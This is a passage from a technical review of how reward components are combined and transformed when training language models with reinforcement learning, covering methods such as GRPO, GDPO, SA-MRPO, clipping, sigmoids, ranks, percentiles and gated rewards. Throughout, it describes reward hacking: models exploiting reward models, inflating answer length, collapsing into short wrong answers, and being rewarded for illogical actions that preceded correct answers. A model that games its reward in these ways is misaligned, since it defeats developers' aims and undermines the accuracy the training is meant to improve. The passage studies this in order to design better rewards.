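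SA-MRPO's lead over SAW is about 1.4 standard errors, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The GRPO run also had a format reward and a KL penalty, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others. Wang and colleagues had to adapt Focal Reward, which was built for pairwise scores.

Apart from GRPO, the methods rank in nearly the same order by accuracy as by answer length. The most accurate methods stopped pushing the model toward short answers, which averaged 855 tokens against GDPO's 487. A lower fixed weight on length might have had the same effect, but the comparison doesn't include a GDPO run with one. Raising γ from 0.25 to 1 increased the correctness reward from 0.476 to 0.540 and reduced the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899. This trade-off makes γ a new weight to tune. Wang and colleagues judged 0.75 best here, while 0.5 was best in a separate sweep with a 3-billion-parameter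 model.

Single-run comparisons with GDPO alone show the same pattern. SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of 15 maths comparisons, by up to 5 points, but its answers exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them, though never more than 1.7% of the time. On programming problems, it passed more tests on three of four benchmarks, but its programs crashed at least as often as GDPO's on all four.

Wang and colleagues also corrupted the length reward by setting it to zero for a random share of answers. Corrupting 10% of answers lowered correctness by at most 0.4 points. Corrupting 30% lowered it by 10.2 points for DVAO (almost its whole gain from training), 5.9 for GDPO, 2.3 for SAW and 2.1 for SA-MRPO at γ = 0.75, with one run for each. SA-MRPO's design doesn't make it immune. When 30% of the length scores are set to zero, their average can't exceed 0.7, so the length weight can't fall below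 0.3^0.75, or 0.41, and the method keeps pushing for length reward that no answer can earn.

### When the headroom isn't real

A reward's maximum can be unreachable even when the data isn't corrupted. In some of Wang and colleagues' runs, the length score fell from the first token, so only an empty answer could have earned the full score. A judge that never gives more than 8 out of 10 also makes the maximum unreachable. A correctness reward that the model never earns keeps all its headroom and the largest weight, but it contributes nothing to any group, so the rewards that still vary determine the update after the batch step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that unearned reward is not the same as achievable improvement. Developers can reduce the error by replacing the theoretical maximum with the best average achieved in a separate run on that reward alone.

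Wang and colleagues show that a discounted reward can decline again if the other rewards push it down more than its own reduced weight pushes it up. Suppose two rewards have gradients of equal size with a correlation of −0.3 between their directions. An update lowers the first reward once its weight drops below 30% of the second's. In the example with format at 0.98, format's weight was 7% of correctness's. As format declines, its headroom grows and its weight rises. If correctness stayed at 0.30 and nothing else changed, format would settle at about 0.86, where its weight reaches 30% of correctness's, a level no developer chose.

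The discount matters most for safety. If 99% of answers are harmless, SA-MRPO's rule at γ = 0.75 cuts the safety reward's weight to about 3% of its stated value, although developers may care most about the remaining 1%. For a reward with a required level, it is better to set a limit, as in Safe RLHF, or to exempt the reward's weight from the discount.

Changing the weights during training also makes a run harder to audit. The combined reward measures different things at step 100 and step 1,000, so a rising curve no longer shows improvement. The correct but badly formatted answer from the group of 16 could be pushed down early in training and up later, even if every component score were the same. Developers can recover most of the lost information by logging each component's raw average and current weight at every step, and by scoring saved checkpoints with one fixed set of weights written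 down before training.

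## Clipping, squashing, ranks and quantiles

Whitening, per-component normalization and adaptive weights all multiply a component's scores within a group by a single number, so a gap of two points stays twice as large as a gap of one. Developers can instead pass each score through a function that shrinks large gaps more than small ones, or keeps only the order of the scores. They do this mostly with reward model scores, which have no fixed range.

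The table shows the result of applying four such functions to the reward model's scores in the four-rollout group, with the verifier and format check unchanged. The last row assumes that the scores of a reference model's answers to the same prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

| Transform of the score s | Scores of A, B, C, D | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2, 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 3, 4 |
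| Clip to between −1 and 1 | −1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)) | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | 2.12, 2.50, 1.88, 0.98 |
| Rank in the group, from 0 to 1 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 2, 2.33, 1.67, 1 |
| Share of reference answers beaten | 0.16, 0.50, 0.84, 0.98 | 2.16, 2.50, 1.84, 0.98 |

The sigmoid, the ranks and the percentiles all put the correct answers, A and B, ahead of the wrong ones. They squeeze the reward model's scores into a range one point wide, and a correct answer earns one point from the verifier, so a wrong answer with the same format can at most tie. Clipping to −1 and 1 leaves a range of two points, and the correct B then ties with the wrong C, while the correct A ties with D, which fails both checks. Limits of −0.4 and 0.4 would have given A, B, C and D sums of 1.6, 2, 1.4 and 0.4, with both correct answers ahead.

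Narrowing a component's range keeps it from dominating the verifier only in groups where the verifier's rewards differ. When every answer in a group gets the same verifier reward, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the narrowing. Developers also have to transform the component before adding it to the other rewards. None of the four functions reverses the order of two scores, so if they transformed the combined reward instead, no answer would overtake D.

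### Clipping

Clipping with limits of −1 and 1 replaces a score s with min(1, max(−1, s)). Differences between scores within the limits stay the same, and an extreme score can't outweigh everything else. The score of 50 that inflated the standard deviation of a whole batch under whitening would become 1.

DeepMind's early Atari agents turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1, so that the same learning rate would work for dozens of games with very different scoring. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping each is worth 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues argued when they proposed PopArt that an agent trained this way maximizes how often it earns points rather than how many.

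Clipping a reward model's scores loses information in the same way. If the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, 62% of them lie beyond limits of −1 and 1. Two answers clipped to the same limit get the same score, so the component doesn't favor either one in training. This is what it means for the gradient to vanish outside the limits.

Scores usually rise during training, which makes this worse. If the average reaches 3, 84% of answers hit the upper limit. In a quarter of groups of eight, all the answers do, so the component has no influence on those groups. This is fine if answers only have to meet a minimum standard on that component, but not if they should keep improving. If the other components are constant within a group of eight and only one answer falls below the limit, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, whether it missed by 0.01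 or by 3.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several transforms on a single reward model. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO, and had another language model compare its answers with those of the starting model. The win rates below control for answer length, and 50% means no improvement. MT-Bench tests conversation and is scored out of 10.

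| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Whitened with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Scaled to 0–1 with the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference answer's score | 70.8% | 5.06 |

With the raw score, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. Clipping didn't prevent this, and the answers grew to more than three times their original length. Clipping probably failed because the upper limit rose with the running mean. As the model raised its scores, the limit rose too, so there was always more reward to earn. Fixed ceilings on the raw score, such as 5, reduced the damage. In *Secrets of RLHF*, clipping whitened rewards to a narrow band delayed the warning signs but didn't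 prevent them.

PPO's own clipping, which stops the push on a token once its probability has moved far enough, is a different operation and doesn't balance components. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability now and its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the usual limit of 0.2, the quantity to maximize is

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where A is the advantage. Suppose A is the sum of a part from the verifier and a part from the reward model. The clip either leaves both parts in place or removes both, so their balance within a token's update never changes. On the first pass through the data ρ is 1 for every token, and the clip does nothing at all. The survey by Wang and colleagues accordingly treats the ratio and the advantage as separate factors of the update.

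### Squashing with a sigmoid or tanh

The sigmoid turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, and tanh turns it into a number between −1 and 1. Both keep scores in the same order, but they shrink the gaps between scores more the further the scores are from zero. If a component's scores are all close to their average, squashing multiplies their standard deviation by the slope of the curve at that average.

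| Average score | Slope of the sigmoid | Slope of tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0013 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.00002 |

The slope of the squashing function acts as an implicit weight on the component. Near zero, tanh is four times as steep as the sigmoid, so replacing the sigmoid with tanh multiplies the component's variance in the sum by 16. In the four-rollout group, tanh gives sums of 1.04, 2.00, 1.96 and 1.00, almost the same as clipping, because both have a range two points wide.

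This hidden weight falls as scores rise. If the average score drifts from 0 to 4 during training, the sigmoid's slope drops 14-fold and the component's variance about 200-fold. At high scores, the slope nearly equals 1 minus the squashed score, which is the headroom that SA-MRPO uses. A sigmoid therefore reduces the influence of a nearly saturated component much as SA-MRPO does at γ = 1, but it acts on raw scores and doesn't require a batch mean.

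The same shrinking can make a reward model ineffective from the start. The sigmoid turns scores of 6 and 7 into 0.9975 and 0.9991, a gap of 0.0016. Fu and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting the reward model's score for a reference answer that the starting model wrote for the same prompt. If that reference also scores 6, the answers get 0.50 and 0.73. They call the method Preference as Reward, because the sigmoid of a score difference is the probability, according to the reward model, that a rater would prefer the answer to the reference.

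Two of their comparisons show how much the starting slope matters. Subtracting the reference score raised win rates for every curve they tried. They also shifted a steeper sigmoid three points to the right, which made its slope at zero almost 700 times smaller than the standard sigmoid's. The model trained with this curve learned slowly at first and later exploited the reward model.

Fu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to PPO's value function, which has trouble predicting rewards that keep growing. They prove that for token rewards between −1 and 1, the variance of the summed rewards is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With their setting of 0.999, that limit is one million, so the theorem explains little. The experiments are more persuasive. On a second dataset, PPO with raw scores collapsed for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma and an 8-billion-parameter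 Llama, while runs with the sigmoid stayed stable. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did not collapse with or without the sigmoid.

The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no value function. Fu and colleagues also found little gain when they compared the best checkpoint of each run, so the sigmoid mostly prevented decline after the peak. All of these runs used one reward model and no verifier, so they support bounding a learned score but don't measure how a sigmoid affects the balance between several rewards.

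*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* combines a reward model for helpfulness with one for harmlessness, and reports substantial improvements over adding the untransformed scores. The transformation takes the logarithm of the sigmoid of each centred score, which flattens high scores and leaves low ones almost unchanged. Suppose one answer scores 5 on helpfulness and −5 on harmlessness, and another scores 0 on both. The raw sums tie at 0. With the log-sigmoid, the first answer gets −5.01 and the second −1.39, so being very helpful can't make up for being harmful.

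The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, though, so a very low score can still outweigh all the others. In the four-rollout group, it gives sums of −0.13, 1.31, 0.87 and −0.02, and the correct rollout, A, comes last because of its score of −2. In Fu and colleagues' test, the log-sigmoid reached a win rate of 47.6%, compared with 70.8% for the sigmoid.

The logit, which Meta applied to Llama 2's reward scores, stretches scores instead of squashing them. Its slope is 4 at a score of 0.5 and about 100 at 0.99. This helps when rare failures matter, but it also raises the effective weight of a component that is close to its maximum and enlarges the classifier's errors there by the same factor.

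### Ranks

Ranking keeps the order of the scores but discards the size of the gaps between them. In a group of G rollouts, the best gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced between them, 1/(G − 1) apart. The standard deviation therefore depends only on G (it is 0.33 for eight rollouts), and the reward model's unit and outliers don't affect it.

Evolution strategies, an older way of training neural networks, make many copies of a model with small random changes, score each copy and move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. Implementations commonly convert the scores to ranks before updating the parameters, so that one copy with an extreme score doesn't determine the update.

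Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, brought the idea to language models. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization replaces GRPO's advantage with

A = 2 − 4(k − 1)/(G − 1)

where k is the answer's rank, with 1 for the best. Four rollouts get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. Choi and colleagues argue that developers train reward models on pairs of answers, so the models learn which answer is better far more reliably than by how much. GRPO uses the size of the difference anyway, and an algorithm that ignores it should suffer less from the model's errors.

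Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained with GOPO on summarization and chat, using eight rollouts per prompt, and GPT-5 compared their answers with those from GRPO at the same training step. GOPO's win rate ranged from 46% to 62% across checkpoints, tasks and sampling temperatures. At the final checkpoint it averaged 54% over the 18 reported comparisons, a small lead. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and it got higher scores at earlier checkpoints on a test of instruction following.

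Part of GOPO's speed may come from its larger advantages. The average squared advantage is 1 in GRPO and 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) in GOPO, which is 1.71 for eight rollouts, so GOPO's advantages are about 1.3 times as large. Choi and colleagues report that models trained with GOPO drift from the starting model faster. The Adam optimizer can cancel a constant factor in the gradient, but the KL penalty doesn't grow with the advantages, so it restrains GOPO less. A GRPO run with advantages multiplied by 1.3 would show how much of GOPO's lead is due to the ranks.

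Choi and colleagues used one reward model at a time. If developers add several rewards and then apply GOPO to the total, the rollouts rank in the same order as under the plain sum, and in the four-rollout group D still gets the strongest push. Ranking the reward model's scores before adding the rewards helps only if the ranks have a suitable range. On GOPO's scale from −2 to 2, the sums are 0, 1.33, 1.67 and 2, and D again has the highest sum, whereas on a scale from 0 to 1 it has the lowest.

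Ranks work poorly with a verifier because correct answers tie, and the formula assumes that every answer has its own rank. If four of eight answers are correct, code that breaks ties arbitrarily gives them 2, 1.43, 0.86 and 0.29, so the first is pushed up seven times as strongly as the last. If all eight are correct, the code pushes half of them down. Averaging the ranks of tied answers fixes both problems.

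A rank, like a z-score, depends on the other answers in the group. Because the spread of ranks never changes, a component keeps its full influence after the model has mastered it, whereas a sigmoid gradually reduces that influence.

### Percentiles among reference answers

A percentile compares an answer with a fixed set of answers instead of the current group. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 answers to each training prompt from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. An answer's new reward is the share of those 100 that the reward model scores lower, with ties counting as half.

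The result lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the order of the scores, apart from ties between answers that beat the same number of references. It doesn't change if the reward model's scores are multiplied by ten, squashed or transformed by any other increasing function. On the starting model's own answers, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29 on every prompt. Whitening over a reference set can't guarantee an equal spread on every prompt. Balashankar and colleagues found that the relation between a helpfulness reward model's scores and their ranks differed considerably across the ten prompts they checked.

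With 100 reference answers, all the estimated percentiles for a prompt are within 14 percentage points of the true ones with 95% probability. With ten answers, the margin grows to 43 points. Scoring the references takes time, but developers can do it once, before training starts.

Percentiles saturate as the model improves. If its average score rises to two standard deviations above the reference model's, about a third of its answers beat all 100 references and get the same reward, exactly 1, even when some are better than others. Developers can sample new references from a later checkpoint, but this changes the reward for a given answer partway through training.

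Balashankar and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 with PPO. At the same distance from the starting model, percentile rewards won more comparisons than three earlier methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as many on summaries. Percentile rewards performed similarly to GRPO. A larger reward model, which agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, judged the comparisons. The researchers optimized helpfulness and harmlessness in separate runs, so the comparison doesn't cover sums of rewards.

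Because percentiles have a known distribution, developers can choose how to reshape them. Replacing a percentile u with e^(10u) makes a gap near the top count thousands of times as much as an equal gap near the bottom. This suits a product that samples four answers and shows the best one. In that setting, it raised the win rate over the best earlier method by up to 3 points on helpfulness and 8 on summaries. For safety, −e^(−10u) gives the most weight to differences among the worst answers. It raised the win rate by up to 5 points when the comparison used the worst of several samples, which an attacker could get by asking repeatedly.

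Percentiles can also be used to scale rewards. The game-playing agent DreamerV3 divides its summed rewards by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, or by 1 if that distance is less than 1. In the batch of 512 scores, the outlier of 50 raised the standard deviation from 1 to 2.4, but this distance would stay at about 3.3. Because the divisor is at least 1, DreamerV3's division, unlike GRPO's, never enlarges small differences.

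### Beta normalization

The Beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1, such as pass rates. Xiao, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *BNPO*, use it to choose a divisor for rewards that are 0 or 1. Despite the name, the method doesn't compute percentiles. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate each question's pass rate p from its group.
2. Fit a Beta distribution, with parameters a and b, to the mean and variance of the pass rates in the batch.
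3. Set α = 1 + a/3 and β = 1 + b/3, which minimizes the variance of the gradient under their assumptions.
4. Compute the advantage as (R − p)/f(p), where f is the density of a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1).

If α and β are both 1, f is constant and the method only subtracts the mean. If both are 1.5, f is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is GRPO's standard deviation. Otherwise the divisor is largest for questions at the batch's average pass rate.

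With several components, Xiao and colleagues normalize each one separately and average the results. This is per-component normalization with a different divisor, which matters when a component is nearly saturated. Suppose format pass rates average 0.95 across the batch with a standard deviation of 0.1, and correctness pass rates average 0.5 with a variance of 0.05. In the group of 16 where half the answers are correct and one correct answer has the wrong format, the format failure contributes −0.50 and correctness contributes 0.37, so that answer totals −0.13. A wrong answer in the right format gets −0.34. With z-scores, the correct answer's total was −2.87 and the wrong one's was −0.74.

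Xiao and colleagues' experiments don't test this case closely. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths with a correctness reward and a format reward, and average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.2% with GRPO, 25.6% with GRPO after separate normalization and 25.8% with their method. They note that more than 90% of answers earned the format reward in all models, which left little to gain. With only the correctness reward, their method beat the best alternative by 0.6 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.4 on a 7-billion one, but gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

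### When the size of a gap is worth keeping

A reward model's training loss converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one, about 50% for a gap of 0.01 and 95% for a gap of 3. Under this loss, the size of a gap has meaning, whereas the case for ranks assumes that little beyond its sign does. Fu and colleagues found that these probabilities matched the judge's win rates well until the language model started to exploit the reward model. So the size of a gap can be informative early in training and misleading later, when scores lie outside the range of the preference data.

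Ranks treat a near-even preference between two answers the same as a near-certain one. Suppose eight answers are equally good, the reward model's scores differ only through noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the verifier passes half of them. With raw scores, the reward model supplies 0.2% of the variance of the sum. With ranks from 0 to 1, it supplies 30%, all of it noise. Choi and colleagues consider the amplification of small differences an advantage of ranks, which it is if the differences are reliable.

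Per-component normalization also enlarges noise when all the scores in a group are close, but it keeps near-ties together when one answer stands out. Scores of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 9.00 become z-scores of −0.58, −0.58, −0.57 and 1.73, while their ranks are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Percentiles are an intermediate case, since they separate 5.00 from 5.02 only if some reference answers score between them.

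Magnitude matters more for components with natural units. A program that passes 91 of 100 tests is much better than one that passes 10 but hardly better than one that passes 90. For safety, ranks would give the worst answer in each group the same penalty, whether it was slightly rude or contained instructions for a weapon.

Before choosing a transform, developers can test whether the size of a reward model's score gaps is informative. They can sample pairs of answers from the current model, sort the pairs by score gap, and have people or a strong judge pick the better answer in each. If the reward model is right about 55% of the time on small gaps and 90% on large ones, ranks would discard useful information, and a sigmoid or clipping with fixed limits would keep more of it. If accuracy is the same at every gap size, ranks lose no useful information. Developers who still prefer ranks can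 give equal ranks to answers whose scores differ by less than the reward model's noise, which they can measure by scoring slightly reworded versions of the same answer.

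## Paying one reward only when another is earned

A sigmoid or a rank limits how many points a reward model can add to a wrong answer, but the wrong answer still collects them. In any weighted sum, enough style or brevity can make up for a wrong answer unless correctness is worth more than everything else combined. A gate removes that trade by paying one component only when the answer has earned another. Liu and colleagues write it with a threshold t:

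gated rₖ = rₖ if rₗ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

If rₗ is a verifier that returns 0 or 1, this is the same as multiplying rₖ by rₗ. The table shows the effect on four made-up answers, with one point for correctness and one for brevity.

| Answer | Plain sum | GRPO advantage | Gated sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 2 | +1.41 | 2 | +1.51 |
| Correct, long | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.30 |
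| Wrong, short | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.90 |

When the correctness and brevity rewards are simply added, a long correct answer scores the same as a short wrong one. The gate gives the brevity reward only to correct answers, so the long correct answer scores higher, and training no longer favours short wrong answers over long wrong ones.

A gate controls how the answers rank but doesn't control the sign of their advantages. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that the other components of a weighted sum can give a correct answer a negative advantage. This can still happen with a gate. If all four answers are correct and only one is long, the long one gets an advantage of −1.73.

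The gate also changes when long reasoning is worth its length. In the plain sum, it pays only if it raises the chance of a correct answer, from q_short to q_long, by more than the weight w on brevity. With the gate, a short answer earns (1 + w) points when it is correct and nothing otherwise, so long reasoning earns more if

q_long > (1 + w) × q_short

Suppose short reasoning solves a problem 10% of the time and long reasoning solves it 30% of the time. Under the plain sum, short reasoning scores higher even at w = 0.25, with 0.35 against 0.30. Under the gated sum, long reasoning scores higher even at w = 1, with 0.30 against 0.20.

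### GDPO with a gated length reward

Liu and colleagues repeated their maths experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, but gave the point for staying within 4,000 tokens only to correct answers. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers over the limit.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6% / 26.0% | 94.1% / 0.5% | 93.2% / 2.7% | 93.9% / 0.1% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
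| AIME | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| AMC | 82.9% / 57.2% | 83.8% / 0.6% | 82.9% / 8.6% | 84.0% / 0.3% | 85.9% / 3.8% |
| Minerva | 49.8% / 41.8% | 53.2% / 0.2% | 53.2% / 2.5% | 53.8% / 0.1% | 53.4% / 1.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 58.2% / 60.6% | 60.2% / 1.1% | 59.1% / 10.3% | 59.7% / 0.4% | 60.8% / 6.2% |

On AIME, the gate raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, making it the only run to beat the untrained model there. However, the share of answers exceeding the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the gate, GRPO gained 3.1 points on AIME, but 29.2% of its answers exceeded the limit, and it lost about a point on three of the other four benchmarks. These appear to be single runs, and AIME scores are noisy, so the rise in over-length answers is much better established than the gains in accuracy. Correctness dipped only slightly at the start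 of training, whereas the ungated length reward had caused a large drop.

The gate also made the effect of the weights more predictable. Without it, lowering the weight on length had little effect until the weight reached 0.25. With it, each step from 1 down to 0.25 raised the share of over-length answers on both MATH and AIME. The break-even conditions may explain the difference. In the plain sum, the choice among weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 matters only on problems where long reasoning adds more than 50 percentage points to the chance of success, and such problems are probably rare. With the gate, long reasoning breaks even at those weights when it multiplies the chance of success by 2, 1.75 or 1.5, and many hard problems could fall in that range.

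Choosing a threshold is harder when the main reward is graded. In their programming experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the length point only to programs that passed every test. A short program that passes nine of ten tests scores 0.9, and one that passes all ten scores 2, so the last test adds eleven times as much as any other. This suits code that has to work completely, but it doesn't reward keeping a nearly correct program short.

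### Multiplying the rewards

The Indian education company PhysicsWallah trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B further for university entrance exams, multiplying an accuracy reward by a format reward (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Aryabhata 2*). When the reward was accuracy alone, the model often gave a correct answer straight after its reasoning, without an explanation that a student could follow.

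Their format factor is itself the product of two parts. The first depends on the length of the final answer and is 0 below 100 characters, 0.6 from 100, 0.8 from 250 and 1 from 500. The second is 1 when the final answer makes up 30% to 70% of the whole output and shrinks towards 0 outside that range. A correct answer with a 300-character explanation after 2,700 characters of reasoning gets 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.27.

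Multiplying correctness by other rewards puts correctness strictly first only if a wrong answer scores exactly zero. Rastogi and colleagues give half credit to a multiple-choice answer that has the right value but the wrong label. With perfect format, such an answer earns 0.5, more than a fully correct answer that scores 0.27. The reward used to train GPT-5 multiplies helpfulness by safety, which also lets a higher score on one make up for a lower score on the other.

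Yan and colleagues multiplied correctness by an efficiency score to prevent the model from stopping early at the expense of accuracy, but the product only partly prevents this. A correct answer earns 1 after one round of reasoning and 0.36 after five, so stopping after one round has the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of being correct is more than 36% of its chance after five. This is consistent with the loss of accuracy in their runs. On AIME 2024, their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 50.9% with the correctness reward alone and 44.0% with the product. For a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy fell from 58.7% to 56.7%, while output shrank from 15,700 to 10,300 tokens. If the lowest efficiency score were 0.8 instead of 0.36, stopping after one round would have the higher expected reward only if the chance of being correct were more than 80% of the chance after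 five.

### When the parser is the gate

A gate is often present even when developers haven't written one explicitly, because a verifier has to find an answer before it can mark it correct. In Yan and colleagues' system, a rollout ends as soon as the model breaks the required structure, so if that happens before the model reaches a conclusion, the verifier has no answer to accept. *FrameThinker* has the same kind of gate because it ends an attempt when the model takes an invalid action.

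A bonus that depends on a correct answer can still reward behaviour that didn't help. He et al. gave the model a bonus for using an action only when its final answer was correct, which stopped the collapse they had seen with an unconditional bonus. But the model sometimes reached the right answer after an action that made no sense, such as requesting different frames from the ones its reasoning had just chosen, and the bonus reinforced those actions too.

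They therefore added a second gate, a set of rules that checks each attempt for redundant actions and for mismatches between reasoning and action. An attempt that fails scores zero even if its answer is right. The rules also improved accuracy in their small-scale runs. Some of the gain may come from also using the rules at inference, where they let the system retry after an illogical action.

### A gated score must not be negative

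In the four-rollout group, suppose the reward model's raw score counts only when the verifier passes, while the format point stays outside the gate.

| Rollout | Verifier | Gated reward model | Format | Sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −0.90 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1.51 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.30 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |

The gate has removed the points that put C and D on top, but the correct answer A now scores below the wrong answer C and ties with D. Without the reward model's score, A would have scored 2. Getting the answer wrong would have avoided that score and lost only one point. Normalizing each component after the gate doesn't fix this, since A's total is then −0.15 and C's is +0.15.

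Making the score non-negative before gating it fixes this. With a sigmoid, A gets 2.12, B gets 2.50, and C and D stay at 1 and 0. Adding a constant also works, but it makes correctness worth more. In a plain sum, GRPO cancels a constant added to every reward model score. Behind a gate, only correct answers receive the constant, so adding 2 has the same effect as raising the verifier's reward by 2. The reward model's arbitrary zero point therefore matters. If its scores average 50, correctness is worth about 51 points and an ungated format check has almost no influence. Z-scores are a poor choice for gating because about half of them are negative.

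*What Broke & Why* gates a mixture of bonuses and deductions, where the same problem can occur. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. The main reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for word overlap with the reference answer, and the others covered the use of evidence, the number of searches, redundancy and invalid actions. When the rewards were simply added together, the training reward reached about 0.50 by step 1,000, while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and doubling the maximum length only delayed the collapse to step 1,416.

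Verma then changed the reward to F1 + g × (the other components), with g = F1 × sigmoid(F1). The factor g is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 at an F1 of 1. Verma reports that the model no longer raised its reward by getting worse at the task. In a comparison run, training on the sum without g did not collapse but gave worse results than training with g. However, a perfect answer scores less than a completely wrong one if the deductions exceed the bonus for evidence by more than 1.37 points.

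This smooth gate gives nearly correct answers some credit for good behaviour and avoids a jump in reward at an arbitrary threshold. Verma prefers it to a hard gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that doesn't help because the policy gradient never differentiates the reward.

### Brevity bonuses for correct answers only

Most gated recipes from 2025 and 2026 concern response length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes LASER, which gives a bonus to correct answers within a target length, and S-GRPO, which rewards a correct answer less the later the model stops reasoning. *ETR* (2026) gives a wrong answer −1 and a correct answer 1 plus a bonus based on the trend of the model's entropy. A correct answer therefore still scores higher than a wrong one when the bonus is moderately negative.

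*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gate prevents collapse. The experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths with GRPO for 1,200 steps, using 16 rollouts per problem. All eight configurations with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed into very short, inaccurate answers. Of the six configurations that applied the length term only to correct answers or used an all-or-nothing threshold, one collapsed.

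The comparison in which only the coefficient on wrong answers changed is less clear. The untrained model scored 88.8% on MATH500. Runs with coefficients of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 ended between 61.8% and 66.2%. Two runs with a coefficient of zero, differing only in their random seed, ended at 84.4% and 59.6%, so the gate alone failed in one of the two. The printed formula for these runs deducts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, the reverse of the penalty described in the analysis. Either the formula has a sign error or the analysis doesn't apply to these runs.

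A length term, however small its coefficient, decides the whole update in groups where the answers are all correct or all wrong. This explains the collapse more simply than Lee and colleagues do. They attribute it to advantages that grow without limit as the lengths in a group converge, but no advantage can exceed 3.87 in a group of 16. Applying the length term only to correct answers removes it from groups where every answer is wrong, and the same kind of gate would have removed the prediction reward from the ALFWorld agents' all-fail groups. When every answer is correct, the gate removes nothing, and brevity alone sets the advantages. If 88% of training answers are correct, this happens in at least 13% of groups of 16, which could explain the failed run.

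Their method, ACOER, adds two controls to the gate. The first measures length against a budget that follows the recent average length of correct answers. The second raises the weight on brevity by 2% at a time and cuts it by 5% whenever accuracy has dropped by more than two points over 100 steps. The model ended at 88.4% on MATH500 with 2,134 tokens per answer, against 5,553 before training. GRPO on accuracy alone reached 88.8% with 4,091 tokens. Because one of the two runs with a fixed gate also stayed stable, a single successful run with the controls wouldn't show that they prevent collapse.

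### What a gate costs

A gated reward gives little or no training signal when the model rarely earns the main reward. One baseline in *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) compares lengths among correct answers only, and its code gives every answer a length reward of zero when at most one in the group is correct. With eight rollouts per group, this happens in 81% of groups if each answer has a 10% chance of being correct, and in 3.5% if the chance is 50%. Verma warns that gating on a task the model almost never solves brings back the problem of having no reward, and suggests supervised examples, partial credit or easier questions first.

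Rastogi and colleagues did something like this. For the first 300 training steps, they used questions that the starting model had solved in all four attempts. The accuracy factor was presumably 1 for most of those answers, so the model could learn the format from the other factor before the questions became hard.

A gate's errors also affect every reward that depends on it. Even the best rule-based checker in the HERO tests missed almost a third of the correct answers. When the rewards are simply added, a correct answer that the checker rejects loses its correctness point but can still earn up to one point for clarity, whereas with a gate it loses both. A wrong answer that fools a lenient verifier collects every bonus, which increases the reward for fooling the verifier.

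Multiplying rewards also lets a single zero erase all the others. In *Aryabhata 2*, a correct answer with a 90-character explanation scores zero, the same as a wrong one. If it is the only correct answer in its group, the whole group scores zero and the model learns nothing from it. Factors well above zero can also shrink the reward considerably when multiplied, as four scores of 0.8 give only 0.41. Developers can limit these losses by giving each auxiliary factor a floor. For example, multiplying by 0.5 + 0.5 × format lets a correct answer keep at least half its reward even if its format score is zero.

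### When a weighted sum is better

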